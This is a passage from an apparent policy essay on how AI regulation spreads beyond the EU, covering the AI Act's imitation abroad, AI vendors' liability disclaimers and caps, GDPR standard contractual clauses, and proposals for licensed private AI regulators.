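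The headline finding was that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. That is a share of a share of a share:

- 13% of 2,973 companies say they follow a formal framework for governing AI, which is about 386;
- 53% of those cite the AI Act, which is about 205;
- 47% of those are based outside the EU, which is about 96.

Roughly 3% of the sample are non-EU companies that cite the Act. Because the percentages are rounded, there could be anywhere from about 91 to 102 of these companies. Of this group, 35%, or about 34, are American, and about 28% are Asian, or 27 of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample. Nearly 40% of the group are information technology firms.

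The same data contain a more favourable result for legislation. Among companies that follow any framework, 12% (about 46) cite NIST's voluntary risk framework and 10% (about 39) cite ISO/IEC standards on AI, while 205 cite the Act. Companies could name several frameworks, and 43.6% named something outside the researchers' list, but about five times as many cited the Act as cited either NIST's framework or the ISO/IEC standards. The Foundation takes this as a sign that companies are more likely to follow a framework with legal force.

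Legal force also makes the 96 hard to interpret. Euronews introduced the figure by saying that nearly half of the citing companies had no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the location of a company's headquarters alone doesn't determine whether the Act applies to it. A software firm in Texas that sells a recruitment agent in Germany will have to comply, as the Foundation points out. Some of the 96 are probably preparing to obey a law that binds them, and others may be extending it to customers it doesn't protect. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask each company whether it applies the Act to products that never reach Europe.

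A company can also cite a law without obeying it. Companies that mention the Act tend to have an AI strategy, board oversight and some openness about their data, and on these points the non-EU companies do better than the EU ones. But among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Across the whole sample, 12.4% report a policy on human oversight of AI, and 15.4% say they can trace the ethical effects of their systems to a responsible person or organisation. Some companies may do more than they publish, but most companies' public documents don't show who is in charge.

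### Which states have copied the Act

Imitation by other governments would matter more to the Nairobi hospital's applicants, because a Kenyan statute could bind the hospital, but there has been little imitation so far. After South Korea passed its law in December 2024, CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks and that both drafts were stuck. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred lighter rules. Switzerland had rejected the Act's approach. Norway was adopting the Act into national law, but more because it belongs to the European Economic Area than because it was persuaded.

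Some of these positions have changed. Canada's bill lapsed when its Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with EU-style risk categories in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, after industry had weakened some of the provisions on high-risk systems. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk, and it took effect in March 2026. Japan, which CEPA described as relying on voluntary frameworks, now has an AI Promotion Act, most of which took effect in June 2025, according to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026). The Japanese law contains no penalties for companies, so it does not closely follow the EU model.

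South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 2026, shows how much rules can change as they spread. It uses the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency, but developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with a ministry. The Act doesn't require an outside audit or extensive technical documentation, and most supervision happens after a product is on sale. It also provides tax breaks and research money for Korean AI companies.

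CEPA gives several reasons for the lack of laws modeled on the Act. The Act combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even EU lawyers find it hard to follow. It requires spending before a product earns anything. Most governments also expect more benefit than harm from AI, whereas few needed convincing that privacy deserved protection. CEPA adds that a single notorious AI failure could change their minds, and that the Act would then be a ready-made template.

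In the meantime, many countries use softer approaches than legislation. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that states outside the great powers tend to favour soft law and shared international rules. Kenya's national AI strategy of March 2025 drew on UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, as did Nigeria's and Ghana's. Such strategies do not require a hospital, for example, to keep logs.

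### Why the GDPR travelled further

Supporters of the AI Act usually have the GDPR in mind as a precedent. In 2022, four years after it took effect, Siegmann and Anderljung listed six countries with similar rules, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. California and Brazil had passed privacy laws that drew on it, and China had given its citizens comparable protection against companies, but not against the state. Companies also changed their practices. One study found that 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, although no federal law required this.

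The comparison slightly favors the GDPR, because the EU had been influencing other countries' privacy laws since a 1995 directive. Some scholars attribute that directive's influence to an older treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention 108. The AI Act has had only a little over two years to influence other countries, and it had no such forerunner.

A larger difference is that countries had more to gain from copying the GDPR. Governments matched it partly to keep personal data flowing from Europe to their own businesses, and companies in countries that had not done so could fall back on the EU's standard contractual clauses. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, since a Kenyan company gets no easier access to the EU market if Kenya passes a similar law. Siegmann and Anderljung noticed this in the draft Act and thought it implausible that the EU would spread the Act by making market access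 conditional on equivalent laws.

Even when other countries copy a law, the copies may achieve little. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which lets injured people claim against manufacturers. But the directive produced few significant lawsuits in the EU itself, so Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the copies had much practical effect. The directive is the closest precedent they offer for the duty to compensate.

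### Borrowing piece by piece

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the search for copies starts from the wrong model. He borrows Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's idea of "experimentalist governance", in which independent governments face the same problem without knowing which measures work, and none sets the rules for the others. Each tries something, watches what the others do and adopts the parts that suit it. Their laws may converge on whatever proves effective, or stay different where circumstances differ.

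Crum gives three reasons why AI fits this model better than privacy did. Privacy law dealt with familiar harms, while nobody yet knows all the harms AI may cause. Companies have more reason to welcome AI rules, because customers will not trust the products without them. And the market for AI may not concentrate in a few giant firms as the internet economy did. Crum adds that the Act is largely procedural and leaves much of its content open, which makes it a poor candidate for a finished global standard.

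South Korea's law looks like piecemeal borrowing, and so does the EU's early amendment of its own Act. The point about market structure is weaker because, although many companies build agents, most deployments run on models from the same three suppliers. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a few dominant firms can spread a rule quickly, because each can adopt it knowing that its rivals will too. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech worldwide. A rule that binds the model makers could therefore spread in the way Bradford describes, while rules for the thousands of firms that build and use agents could spread piecemeal or not at all. The duties to keep logs and name a responsible person fall mostly on those firms.

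If Crum is right, legislation spreads mainly as ideas that other legislatures can draw on. That may improve laws in the long run, but it is slow, and the ideas give no one legal rights until a legislature enacts them.

### What a copy would contain

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the AI Act to spread but worry that this could lower protection for fundamental rights.

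Their argument begins with the EU's lack of a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The EU therefore based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and modeled it on product safety law, which requires a provider to check its product against technical requirements before selling it. In most cases the provider does the checking itself. The risk of a harm is calculated as its probability multiplied by its severity, which works reasonably well for a machine that might crush a hand but badly for harm to rights that nobody can put a number on, or for small injuries that add up. An agent that ranks foreign-trained nurses slightly too low might do each of them very little harm on any one application and still shut them out of the profession over time.

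The requirements are also abstract, so providers, or the private bodies that write technical standards, decide what they mean in practice. Once a large system is built on a mistaken reading of the law, correcting it can be slow and expensive. A country that copied the Act would copy these weaknesses too. Almada and Radu add that the EU tried to shape the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights along the same lines, which could have made the treaty less useful as a remedy. The treaty can still enter national law separately from the Act, as in Switzerland, which chose to implement it by changing existing statutes instead of copying the Act.

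For Kenya, which has no AI statute, a copy of the Act would probably still be an improvement. The hospital would have to keep logs and put someone in charge of the agent, and a regulator could ask for its records. The danger that Almada and Radu describe is greater in countries that might otherwise have written stronger laws. A copy wouldn't give the hospital's rejected applicants a new right to compensation in either case, because the Act doesn't contain one.

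## The case that private rules spread disclaimers and paperwork

Sceptics focus on who writes private rules. A company drafting its own terms wants to limit what it may have to pay, and a company helping to draft a standard prefers duties it already meets. Most people who accept these rules never read them. Sceptics therefore expect clauses that shift liability to others to spread easily, along with policies, job titles and forms that resemble accountability but don't make anyone pay for mistakes.

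### Policies as proof

The worry about paperwork comes from the sociology of law. Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) examines how American employers responded to the civil rights statutes of the 1960s. The statutes banned discrimination but left open what employers had to do about it, so personnel departments and their lawyers created written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Some of these helped, but others, which Edelman called symbolic, left hiring and pay much as before. Over time, judges began to treat the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, so employers had in effect helped write the test that courts applied to them.

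Ari Waldman, a law professor, found a similar pattern in data protection. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that companies respond to privacy statutes by appointing officers, conducting assessments, training staff and buying compliance software, and that these measures can take the place of protecting privacy.

The Dutch recruitment agency could do the same with its agent by adopting an AI policy, appointing a responsible manager and storing logs that nobody reads. Mueller and Yoo see an advantage in letting companies cite their compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care. That evidence would be an obstacle for the forty nurses, because the agency could produce its file in court even if nobody had checked the agent's decisions.

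Edelman and Waldman were both writing about responses to statutes, so symbolic compliance is not unique to private rules. The AI Act, which Crum calls largely procedural, could produce plenty of it. But a company that wants to weaken a vague statute has to do so through interpretation, while it can write weak terms directly into its own contract. Studies of whether ISO certificates change conduct have had mixed results, so a certificate alone is little evidence that a company behaves differently.

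Mueller and Yoo concede that large firms can steer standards bodies, and earlier research suggests which firms do this best. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies involved in international standard-setting. They found that some firms win and others lose in technical committees, and that influence depends on hearing about a proposal early enough to shape it. European firms tended to do better than American ones because each European country channels its industry's views through a single national body, while American firms deal with many competing ones. A Kenyan nurses' union would be at a much greater disadvantage than either group of firms.

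### Who answers for the output

Published contract terms allow a more direct test of the sceptics' claim. In February 2026, Treude collected 14 documents governing nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Two researchers read them independently and sorted the relevant clauses under four headings:

- who owns what the tool produces;
- who answers for errors, including warranties, liability caps and indemnities;
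- what the provider may do with users' data;
- whether the wording anticipates a tool that acts on its own.

Across the nine tools, providers left users with rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Some providers also required an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims. Replit's users must "indemnify and hold Replit harmless from any loss or damage" resulting from their use of the platform. OpenAI indemnifies some business customers against claims about output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". That exclusion gives customers a financial reason to leave the safeguards on, though sceptics might also see it as another way for a provider to avoid liability.

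These terms barely distinguish a tool that suggests a line of code from an agent that rewrites and installs a program. Treude concludes that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act. Anthropic defines the "Actions" its service may take, such as manipulating software, but the user bears the risk of those too. People usually see the terms once, when they open an account, and seldom see a reminder in the product that they have promised to check the output.

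The sample is small and uneven. It includes an Amazon service agreement from April 2023 and Google's general terms from May 2024, both of which predate most of today's agents. It covers only published terms, so it doesn't show what large customers signed instead.

Chatbot providers assign responsibility to consumers in much the same way. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined what consumers in the EU had to accept in November 2025 to use Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. Two annotators checked each service's documents, 21 in all, against 59 questions. In 57 cases only one annotator recorded a finding, and in 29 the two recorded different findings. An annotator with experience of legal terms helped each pair resolve these differences.

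All six providers made users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for either. They could suspend or close the account of a user whose output broke their rules, but none explained how users could control the output. The provider chooses the training data, hidden instructions and filters, while the user can only reword the request. None promised accuracy, and all reserved the right to change the service without notice.

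Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Mistral may have wanted reports to go through one channel, since the AI Act places the main reporting duty on providers. But the terms did not distinguish businesses from private individuals, so an ordinary user who noticed a dangerous fault and voluntarily reported it to a regulator would have broken the contract. Only one of the six had such a clause, but it blocked a route to accountability that the statute leaves open.

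Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have since revised some of their documents, but a preliminary check by Pandit and colleagues found that several problems remained. Some of the clauses may also be unenforceable. The group argues that several could count as unfair under the EU's 1993 directive on consumer contracts, which is also an obstacle to DeepSeek's requirement that Chinese law apply. The directive protects only consumers, so it would not help the Dutch agency.

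Neither study measures how quickly such clauses spread. But Pandit and colleagues found the same allocation of liability at companies from the United States, France and China, and they cite earlier research by Lilian Edwards and others on how AI companies increasingly base their terms on one another's. A company can copy a competitor's terms quickly, without involving a legislature or committee.

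Disclaimers can also pass down a supply chain, as flow-down clauses do. A model developer disclaims responsibility to the Canadian company, which disclaims it to the Dutch agency. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records discussions of this problem among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. They feared that if every company in the chain relied on disclaimers, the burden would fall on end users, who may be the least able to understand or avoid the risk. They also noted that Singapore and some other countries limit disclaimers by statute.

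### What a cap and an indemnity do

A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. It doesn't bind the nurses, who could sue the Canadian company for their full loss if some law gave them a claim. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) describes an American job applicant's progress with a claim of this sort. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a discrimination suit could proceed against Workday, the software vendor, on the theory that it had acted as the legal agent of the employers that used its screening tool. By May 2025 the case covered applicants over 40 nationwide.

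Liability caps and indemnities decide which company finally bears the loss. Suppose the nurses lose €5,000 each, €200,000 in all, and the Dutch agency pays €2,000 a month for the agent under a contract that caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. If the nurses sue the agency and win, it can recover at most €24,000 from the provider and bears the other €176,000. If they sue the provider instead, and the agency has agreed to indemnify it, the provider pays the €200,000 and then demands it back from the agency. Either way, the company that built the agent and could correct the fault pays little or nothing. If the agency can't afford €200,000, nurses who win a judgment against it may collect little.

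Even the €24,000 is doubtful. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, suppliers typically provide agents "as is" and exclude indirect losses, lost profits and lost data. Their indemnities tend to cover a few intellectual property claims and leave out harm such as biased rejections of job applicants. Many agreements also give the customer no right to see logs or decision traces, or to suspend the agent while it is running. The agency might then have to explain the withdrawn offers to a regulator without being able to find out why the agent withdrew them.

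Some companies now name AI agents in their terms. Docker (2026), which sells tools for building and running software, defines an "AI Agent" in its subscription agreement and counts one as a "User". The agreement makes the customer responsible for deciding which files and network addresses an agent may reach, which is reasonable because the customer controls those settings. Docker also caps its liability for trial services at the greater of $100 and the fees paid.

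PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* lists harsher clauses, though PromptArmor sells alerts about changes in vendors' terms and so gains from alarming its readers. The article quotes Docker refusing liability for an agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker updated its agreement in August 2026, so the wording may have changed. The web-hosting company Cloudways disclaims liability for an "unauthorized action taken by your agent" when a customer relies on its ready-made skills and templates.

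JPMorgan Chase's terms, as PromptArmor reports them, are harder to classify. The bank holds a customer responsible for an agent's errors even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". It also requires agents to identify themselves and label their traffic. The bank presumably wants this for its own protection, but a record showing that a transaction was made by an agent, and whose agent it was, would help anyone trying to trace a mistake.

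### The 88% figure

The most widely repeated numbers on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts and rates their fairness. Mack published them in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, through CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. She compared AI vendors' contracts with software subscription agreements.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Software contracts generally |
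|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights over customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The caps are the least surprising result. Most software vendors limited their liability before AI agents existed, and a seven-point difference could come from which contracts were sampled. The gaps in what vendors promise are wider. AI vendors are about half as likely to promise that they will obey the law, and less than half as likely to promise that their product will work as documented. A vendor may have a fair reason to refuse an open-ended promise to obey the law, because whether a recruitment agent is legal depends partly on how the customer uses it. Still, a customer without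 that promise has to find another way to make the vendor share the cost of a breach.

These percentages should be read with caution. Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling" and doesn't give their number, dates or selection method. She also doesn't say whether they were published terms or signed deals. TermScout sells contract certification, so it has a commercial interest in showing that contracts are unfair.

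The first figure, 88%, has also changed meaning as people have repeated it. In September 2025, Loring and Sevener credited it to an unnamed study and added that the caps often limited damages to monthly subscription fees. *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines*, an online guide for company lawyers, later claimed that 88% of AI vendors cap liability at one month's fee. Mack's article gives the share of vendors with a cap but doesn't break down how high the caps are.

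Other sources report a higher cap. Honigman, a law firm, says most AI vendor agreements cap liability at 12 months of fees, and the trade publication Reworked describes the same practice among the major providers. Loring and Sevener also mention annual fees elsewhere in their article. For the Dutch agency, this would raise the cap from €2,000 to €24,000, which would still cover little of a €200,000 loss.

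### What buyers win when they negotiate

Defenders of private rules reply that suppliers' published terms are open to negotiation. Clifford Chance expects customers who pay a lot for agents to get better warranties, higher liability caps and audit rights, though buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to. It also expects suppliers to commit to more as adoption grows, as they did with subscription software.

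Shelkey (2026), a lawyer who negotiates these deals, reports seeing more contracts with accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor output in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*. He describes the balance as "slowly shifting" where AI performs critical tasks. His firm, Morgan Lewis, had already described more specific clauses in *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*. One lets the customer use a "kill switch" to suspend an agent even if the vendor objects. Another keeps the agent in "shadow mode", where it runs alongside the real process without affecting decisions, until the customer is satisfied with its performance.

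Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers contracts with the firms that build agents into a company's systems. It advises the customer to secure agent logs, decision traces, records of tool use, prompts and model versions, and keep access to them for a period after the contract ends. Because an agent can give different results on the same task, the customer should test it many times against agreed thresholds before accepting it. Mayer Brown also suggests that whoever has the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk.

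Clauses like these could help the nurses even though they never signed the contracts. A kill switch might let the agency stop the agent after three withdrawn offers instead of forty. If logs were preserved, a court could order the agency to produce them. Compensation is harder to improve this way. Mayer Brown finds that liability caps based on fees fit agents badly, since a modest fee can buy a system capable of great harm. It also finds that neither side can model the risk well and that market standards for liability have yet to develop. These law firms describe what they advise and what they see among their own clients, but they don't count how many contracts contain each clause.

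Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) does count clauses, but for business software in general, not only for agents. Common Paper provides free standard contracts and a system for negotiating and signing them, so it can see which terms the parties change. The report draws on 16,140 signed agreements, including some confidentiality agreements, and its 2026 figures cover the year to June.

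About 20% of cloud service agreements now include a negotiated change to the AI terms, up from under 4% in 2024. Over the same period, clauses that forbid a vendor to train models on the customer's data went from under 1% of agreements to 14%. The rapid spread of a private rule that favours customers counts against the claim that only disclaimers spread.

Liability terms have changed less. In 2026, 96% of the agreements capped liability at one times the fees paid, perhaps partly because they shared a template. The share of agreements that left some claims uncapped rose from 1.1% in 2025 to 10.2% in 2026, but these claims mostly concern gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud. Liability for an agent that misread a batch of nursing licences would probably still be capped. The share with a higher cap for indemnities, the clause most likely to cover claims by outsiders, fell from 2.9% in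 2024 to 1.0% in 2026, although some customers may have made indemnities uncapped instead.

In 2026, Common Paper began to see vendors add language of their own that makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output, so some of the 20% are changes in the vendor's favour. Insurance has not made up for this, since only 13% of the agreements require the vendor to carry any, and demand for cover against professional errors, the type closest to an agent's mistakes, has stayed at about 7% since 2024.

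Customers have bargained hardest over their own data. Nobody in these negotiations represents the people an agent might harm, and a customer will pay to protect them only if it expects to bear the cost of harming them. Competition between vendors may not change this. Edwards and her co-authors, whom Pandit and colleagues quote, doubted that competition would improve terms even for users and thought "a de facto cartel" of powerful companies was more likely.

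Legal software offers a more hopeful precedent. In the United States, a lawyer who shares a client's secrets with an outsider can lose the right to keep them out of court. Under *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision, that right survives if the outsider is the lawyer's agent and is necessary to the legal advice. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that vendors selling to law firms therefore often agree to act as a limited agent, follow only authorised instructions, keep data confidential and permit audits.

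Greenwood also surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of this kind, even for paying subscribers. He infers that providers' refusal is a market choice, not a necessity. That seems right, but law firms insist on better terms because a court-made rule would punish them for accepting less. The Dutch agency will come under similar pressure in December 2027, when the AI Act will require it to keep logs and assign oversight. It will then have a reason to reject any provider whose contract makes that impossible.

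## The case for laws that work through contracts and standards

From December 2027, the Dutch agency will have a legal reason to demand a better contract. Some scholars want governments to create such reasons deliberately, and they think governments don't have to choose between legislation and private rules. A statute can set the duty, while contracts, standards and auditors supply the detail and extend the duty to companies abroad that the statute does not reach.

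Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal called this "orchestration" in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009). A government orchestrates when it enlists private bodies to pursue a public goal, either by using its legal authority or by offering softer help such as money and endorsement. Abbott and Snidal later worked with David Levi-Faur on a theory of "regulatory intermediaries", in which a regulator acts on an intermediary, such as an auditor, and the intermediary acts on the company. The intermediary also tells the regulator how well the rules are working. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from this theory.

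Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to license private regulators and set the results those regulators must achieve. Anthropic is one of the companies their proposal would regulate. Nobody has yet built such a system for AI, but the EU has used a simpler one for personal data since 2001.

### How the GDPR travels by contract

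Suppose the Dutch agency sends the Kenyan nurses' files to a licence-checking firm in a country whose privacy protection the European Commission has not approved as adequate. The GDPR forbids this, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent, unless the agency provides safeguards that give the nurses enforceable rights and effective remedies. The agency could write its own safeguards and seek approval for them, but it is easier to sign the standard contractual clauses, a contract the Commission has already written and approved.

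The current text is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). It is intended for recipients whose handling of the data is not directly covered by the GDPR, so their obligations come from the contract instead.

The two firms select the version that suits their roles and fill in the details of the transfer, but they may not change the wording. They may add terms only if these do not contradict the clauses or harm the nurses' rights. If another agreement between the firms conflicts with the clauses, the clauses prevail. The checking firm cannot insert the kind of disclaimer common in AI companies' terms, however strong its bargaining position.

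By signing, the checking firm accepts duties that its own country may not impose. It can use the files only on the agency's instructions, and it must keep them secure, report breaches, and return or delete them at the end. It also submits to an EU regulator and EU courts, so it must answer enquiries, allow audits, and pay compensation if they order it. The law of an EU member state governs the clauses, and that law must let people who are not party to a contract enforce it.

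If the checking firm wants to hire a scanning company in another country, it needs the agency's authorisation and a written contract that protects the files equally well. This is a flow-down clause, but a public authority wrote it and neither company can negotiate it away.

The nurses can enforce most of the clauses even though they signed nothing. The GDPR covers them wherever they live because the agency is in the EU. A nurse can ask for a free copy of the clauses, complain to a named contact point, go to a regulator or court in the EU, and claim compensation for financial or other harm. If the checking firm found out that her file was wrong and told nobody, she could sue the firm under the clauses. None of the AI contracts described so far gives her comparable rights. But the clauses protect her data but not her job, and they might not help if an agent misread an accurate file.

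### How many companies use the clauses

DIGITALEUROPE's *Schrems 2 data transfers survey* (2020) found that 85% of almost 300 businesses used the clauses, including 70% of the small and medium-sized ones. A quarter of the users had their headquarters outside the EU. Bitkom, a German industry association, more recently surveyed 603 companies with at least 20 employees. According to heise online's *Bitkom study*, 62% of them sent personal data outside the EU, and 80% relied on the clauses as a legal basis. If that 80% refers to the companies that sent data, about half of the sample used the clauses. Only 23% relied on approved internal rules for corporate groups, and 21% on the current agreement between the EU and the United States.

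Britain is a better test of whether the clauses spread, because it left the EU and wrote its own transfer agreement. The UK government's *Phase 2 Evaluation of the implementation of IDTAs* estimated that 14–35% of businesses sharing personal data abroad used the EU's clauses in 2024, against 6–23% for the British agreement. Larger firms that operated in the EU recognised that the British text was shorter and simpler, but they preferred the EU clauses with a British addendum because it was easier to use one contract for everything. Companies that make one product for all their markets get the same kind of saving, which drives the Brussels effect.

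All these figures count companies that say they use the clauses, and a company can sign the clauses and then ignore them. Still, the figures show that a public text can enter private contracts on a far larger scale than any voluntary AI standard has reached.

The clauses can also change quickly. The Commission adopted the current version on 4 June 2021, and companies had to move their existing contracts to it by 27 December 2022, less than 19 months later. Writing the new version took longer, and companies relied on clauses written under the older directive for three years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

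### What a contract cannot bind

The EU's highest court set out a limit on the clauses in July 2020, in a case known as Schrems II. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had objected to Facebook's Irish company sending his data to its American parent, where US authorities might obtain it. The court upheld the clauses but struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which the Commission had approved transfers to participating American companies.

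In *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that a contract cannot bind the government of the recipient's country, because that government is not a party to it. If the law there lets officials take the nurses' files, the checking firm may be unable to keep its promises even if it is honest.

The court therefore required the agency, as the exporter, to check before sending any files whether the law of the destination allows the recipient to comply. If it doesn't, the agency must add safeguards that make up for this or stop sending the files. If the agency does neither, the regulator must stop the transfer. Under duties added in the 2021 clauses, the recipient must tell the agency about official demands for the files where possible, and challenge demands that it has reasonable grounds to think are unlawful.

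In DIGITALEUROPE's survey, nine in ten companies that had reassessed their transfers described the cost of these checks as moderate or high. A small business, such as a recruitment agency with a dozen staff, is also poorly equipped to judge another country's surveillance law.

A contract for an AI agent has the same limit. The agency can make its provider promise to hand over logs, but the contract can't override a foreign law that forbids it. The contract also lacks the legal backing that the data clauses have. An exporter that ignores a broken data clause is violating the GDPR, so a regulator can stop the data transfers. If a provider breaks a promise about logs and no statute requires them, the agency can sue or find another supplier, but no one else has to act.

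### The AI Act's counterparts

The AI Act uses private instruments in several places, but none is as strong as the data clauses. Harmonised standards come closest, because a company that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. But following the standard on logging wouldn't help the Canadian company in a dispute about human oversight, or settle whether the company owes the nurses compensation.

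Foreign companies can use these standards as easily as European companies can, but the standards are not ready, which is partly why the EU postponed the duties they support. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, member states had approved one standard, on quality management. Drafts on logging, risk management and cybersecurity were out for public comment, and those on bias and data quality were due to follow in September. The Commission must still accept each standard after publication.

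The Act also applies to the provider's suppliers. The Canadian company might build its agent on another firm's model and use a third firm's tool to read licences. Article 25 requires the company and these suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply, though it exempts most free and open-source tools. The Commission's AI Office may recommend model terms for these agreements. Unlike the data clauses, these terms would be voluntary, so a large supplier could refuse them and offer its own.

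Public bodies have a separate set of model clauses for buying AI, which a network of public buyers prepared with the Commission's support. They developed from clauses the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The March 2025 version has a full text for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. A city council can add them to a purchase contract to require the supplier to keep logs and allow human oversight. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, which leave liability, payment and the choice of law to the rest of the contract.

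Anyone can copy these purchasing clauses, so they could spread widely. A public hospital in Nairobi could attach them to its next order without waiting for a Kenyan AI statute. The hospital would then have a right to the logs, but its rejected applicants would not unless it added a clause for them.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark think existing approaches to AI regulation fail in two ways. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, because most of it is inside AI companies. When governments leave the details to industry, people who are not accountable to the public decide how much risk is acceptable.

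They propose splitting the work between the government and private regulators. The government sets an outcome, such as a ceiling on accidents involving self-driving cars. Private regulators develop ways of achieving it and must show that their methods work to get a licence. Every company in the field must then hire a licensed regulator, which writes requirements for the company, checks that it meets them and penalises breaches. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives an example from hiring, where the outcome might be that a tool does not produce disparities that a court would find unlawful under US discrimination law.

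The private regulators compete for customers on cost and convenience, but they are not supposed to compete on leniency, because the government audits their results and can suspend or revoke their licences. Hadfield compares them with FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities dealers. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, while a government agency approves the rules and oversees FINRA. Unlike the proposed regulators, FINRA has no competitors. Hadfield and Clark want several regulators in each field, partly to attract investment in better testing methods and partly because a government can hardly close down the only one.

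The proposal is also meant to work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems for fairness between demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. Canada licenses all seven. Japan does not trust the panels, and the United Arab Emirates does not trust checks on training data alone. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, but one that hires a training-data auditor can sell only in Canada and Japan. The countries can keep their own targets and do not need a treaty.

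Hadfield and Clark add that a poorer country could rely on richer countries' oversight. For example, Kenya might accept only private regulators licensed by Canada and drop any that lose their licence.

Hadfield's 2026 paper also proposes a public register that links every AI agent to a person or company that can answer for it in court. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers check that a recruit is allowed to work. Suspending an agent's registration would shut it out of the market, even if it were run from abroad. She accepts that private registers are possible, but points out that they can only organise relations between their own members and the parties to a transaction. The nurses are neither members nor parties, so they would need a public register.

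### Verification bodies in American law

Parts of this idea have reached American legislatures, where the private regulators are usually called independent verification organisations. The bills and laws differ on whether companies have to hire one and on who approves it.

| Measure | Must companies hire an auditor? | Who approves the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, signed July 2026 | Yes, large AI developers, every year | The law sets conditions on independence and experience |
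| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | No | A state agency |
| Virginia SB 384, signed April 2026 | No, it orders a study | Not yet decided |
| Federal "Great American AI Act", discussion draft | Yes, developers of the largest models | The federal government, by licence |

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois went further than California and New York, whose laws require disclosure and safety measures from large developers but no outside audit. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The law concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so an agent that withdraws job offers by mistake falls outside its purpose. The federal draft described by DLA Piper (2026) is closest to Hadfield and Clark's plan because it combines a duty to hire a verifier with public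 licensing of verifiers, but it is not yet a formal bill.

California's law covers AI systems in general, which makes it more relevant to agents. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to choose, suspend and remove verification bodies. These bodies may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Companies don't have to use a verification body, but those that do get a modest advantage in court, where an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that their system caused harm.

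That wording responds to Edelman's worry about employment law, that judges will treat a company's paperwork as proof that it behaved well. If the Canadian company sold its agent in California and an applicant sued there, the company could show the jury its audit, and the applicant could still argue that the audit missed the fault. It is unknown whether juries will treat audits this cautiously. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

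### Who makes the value choices

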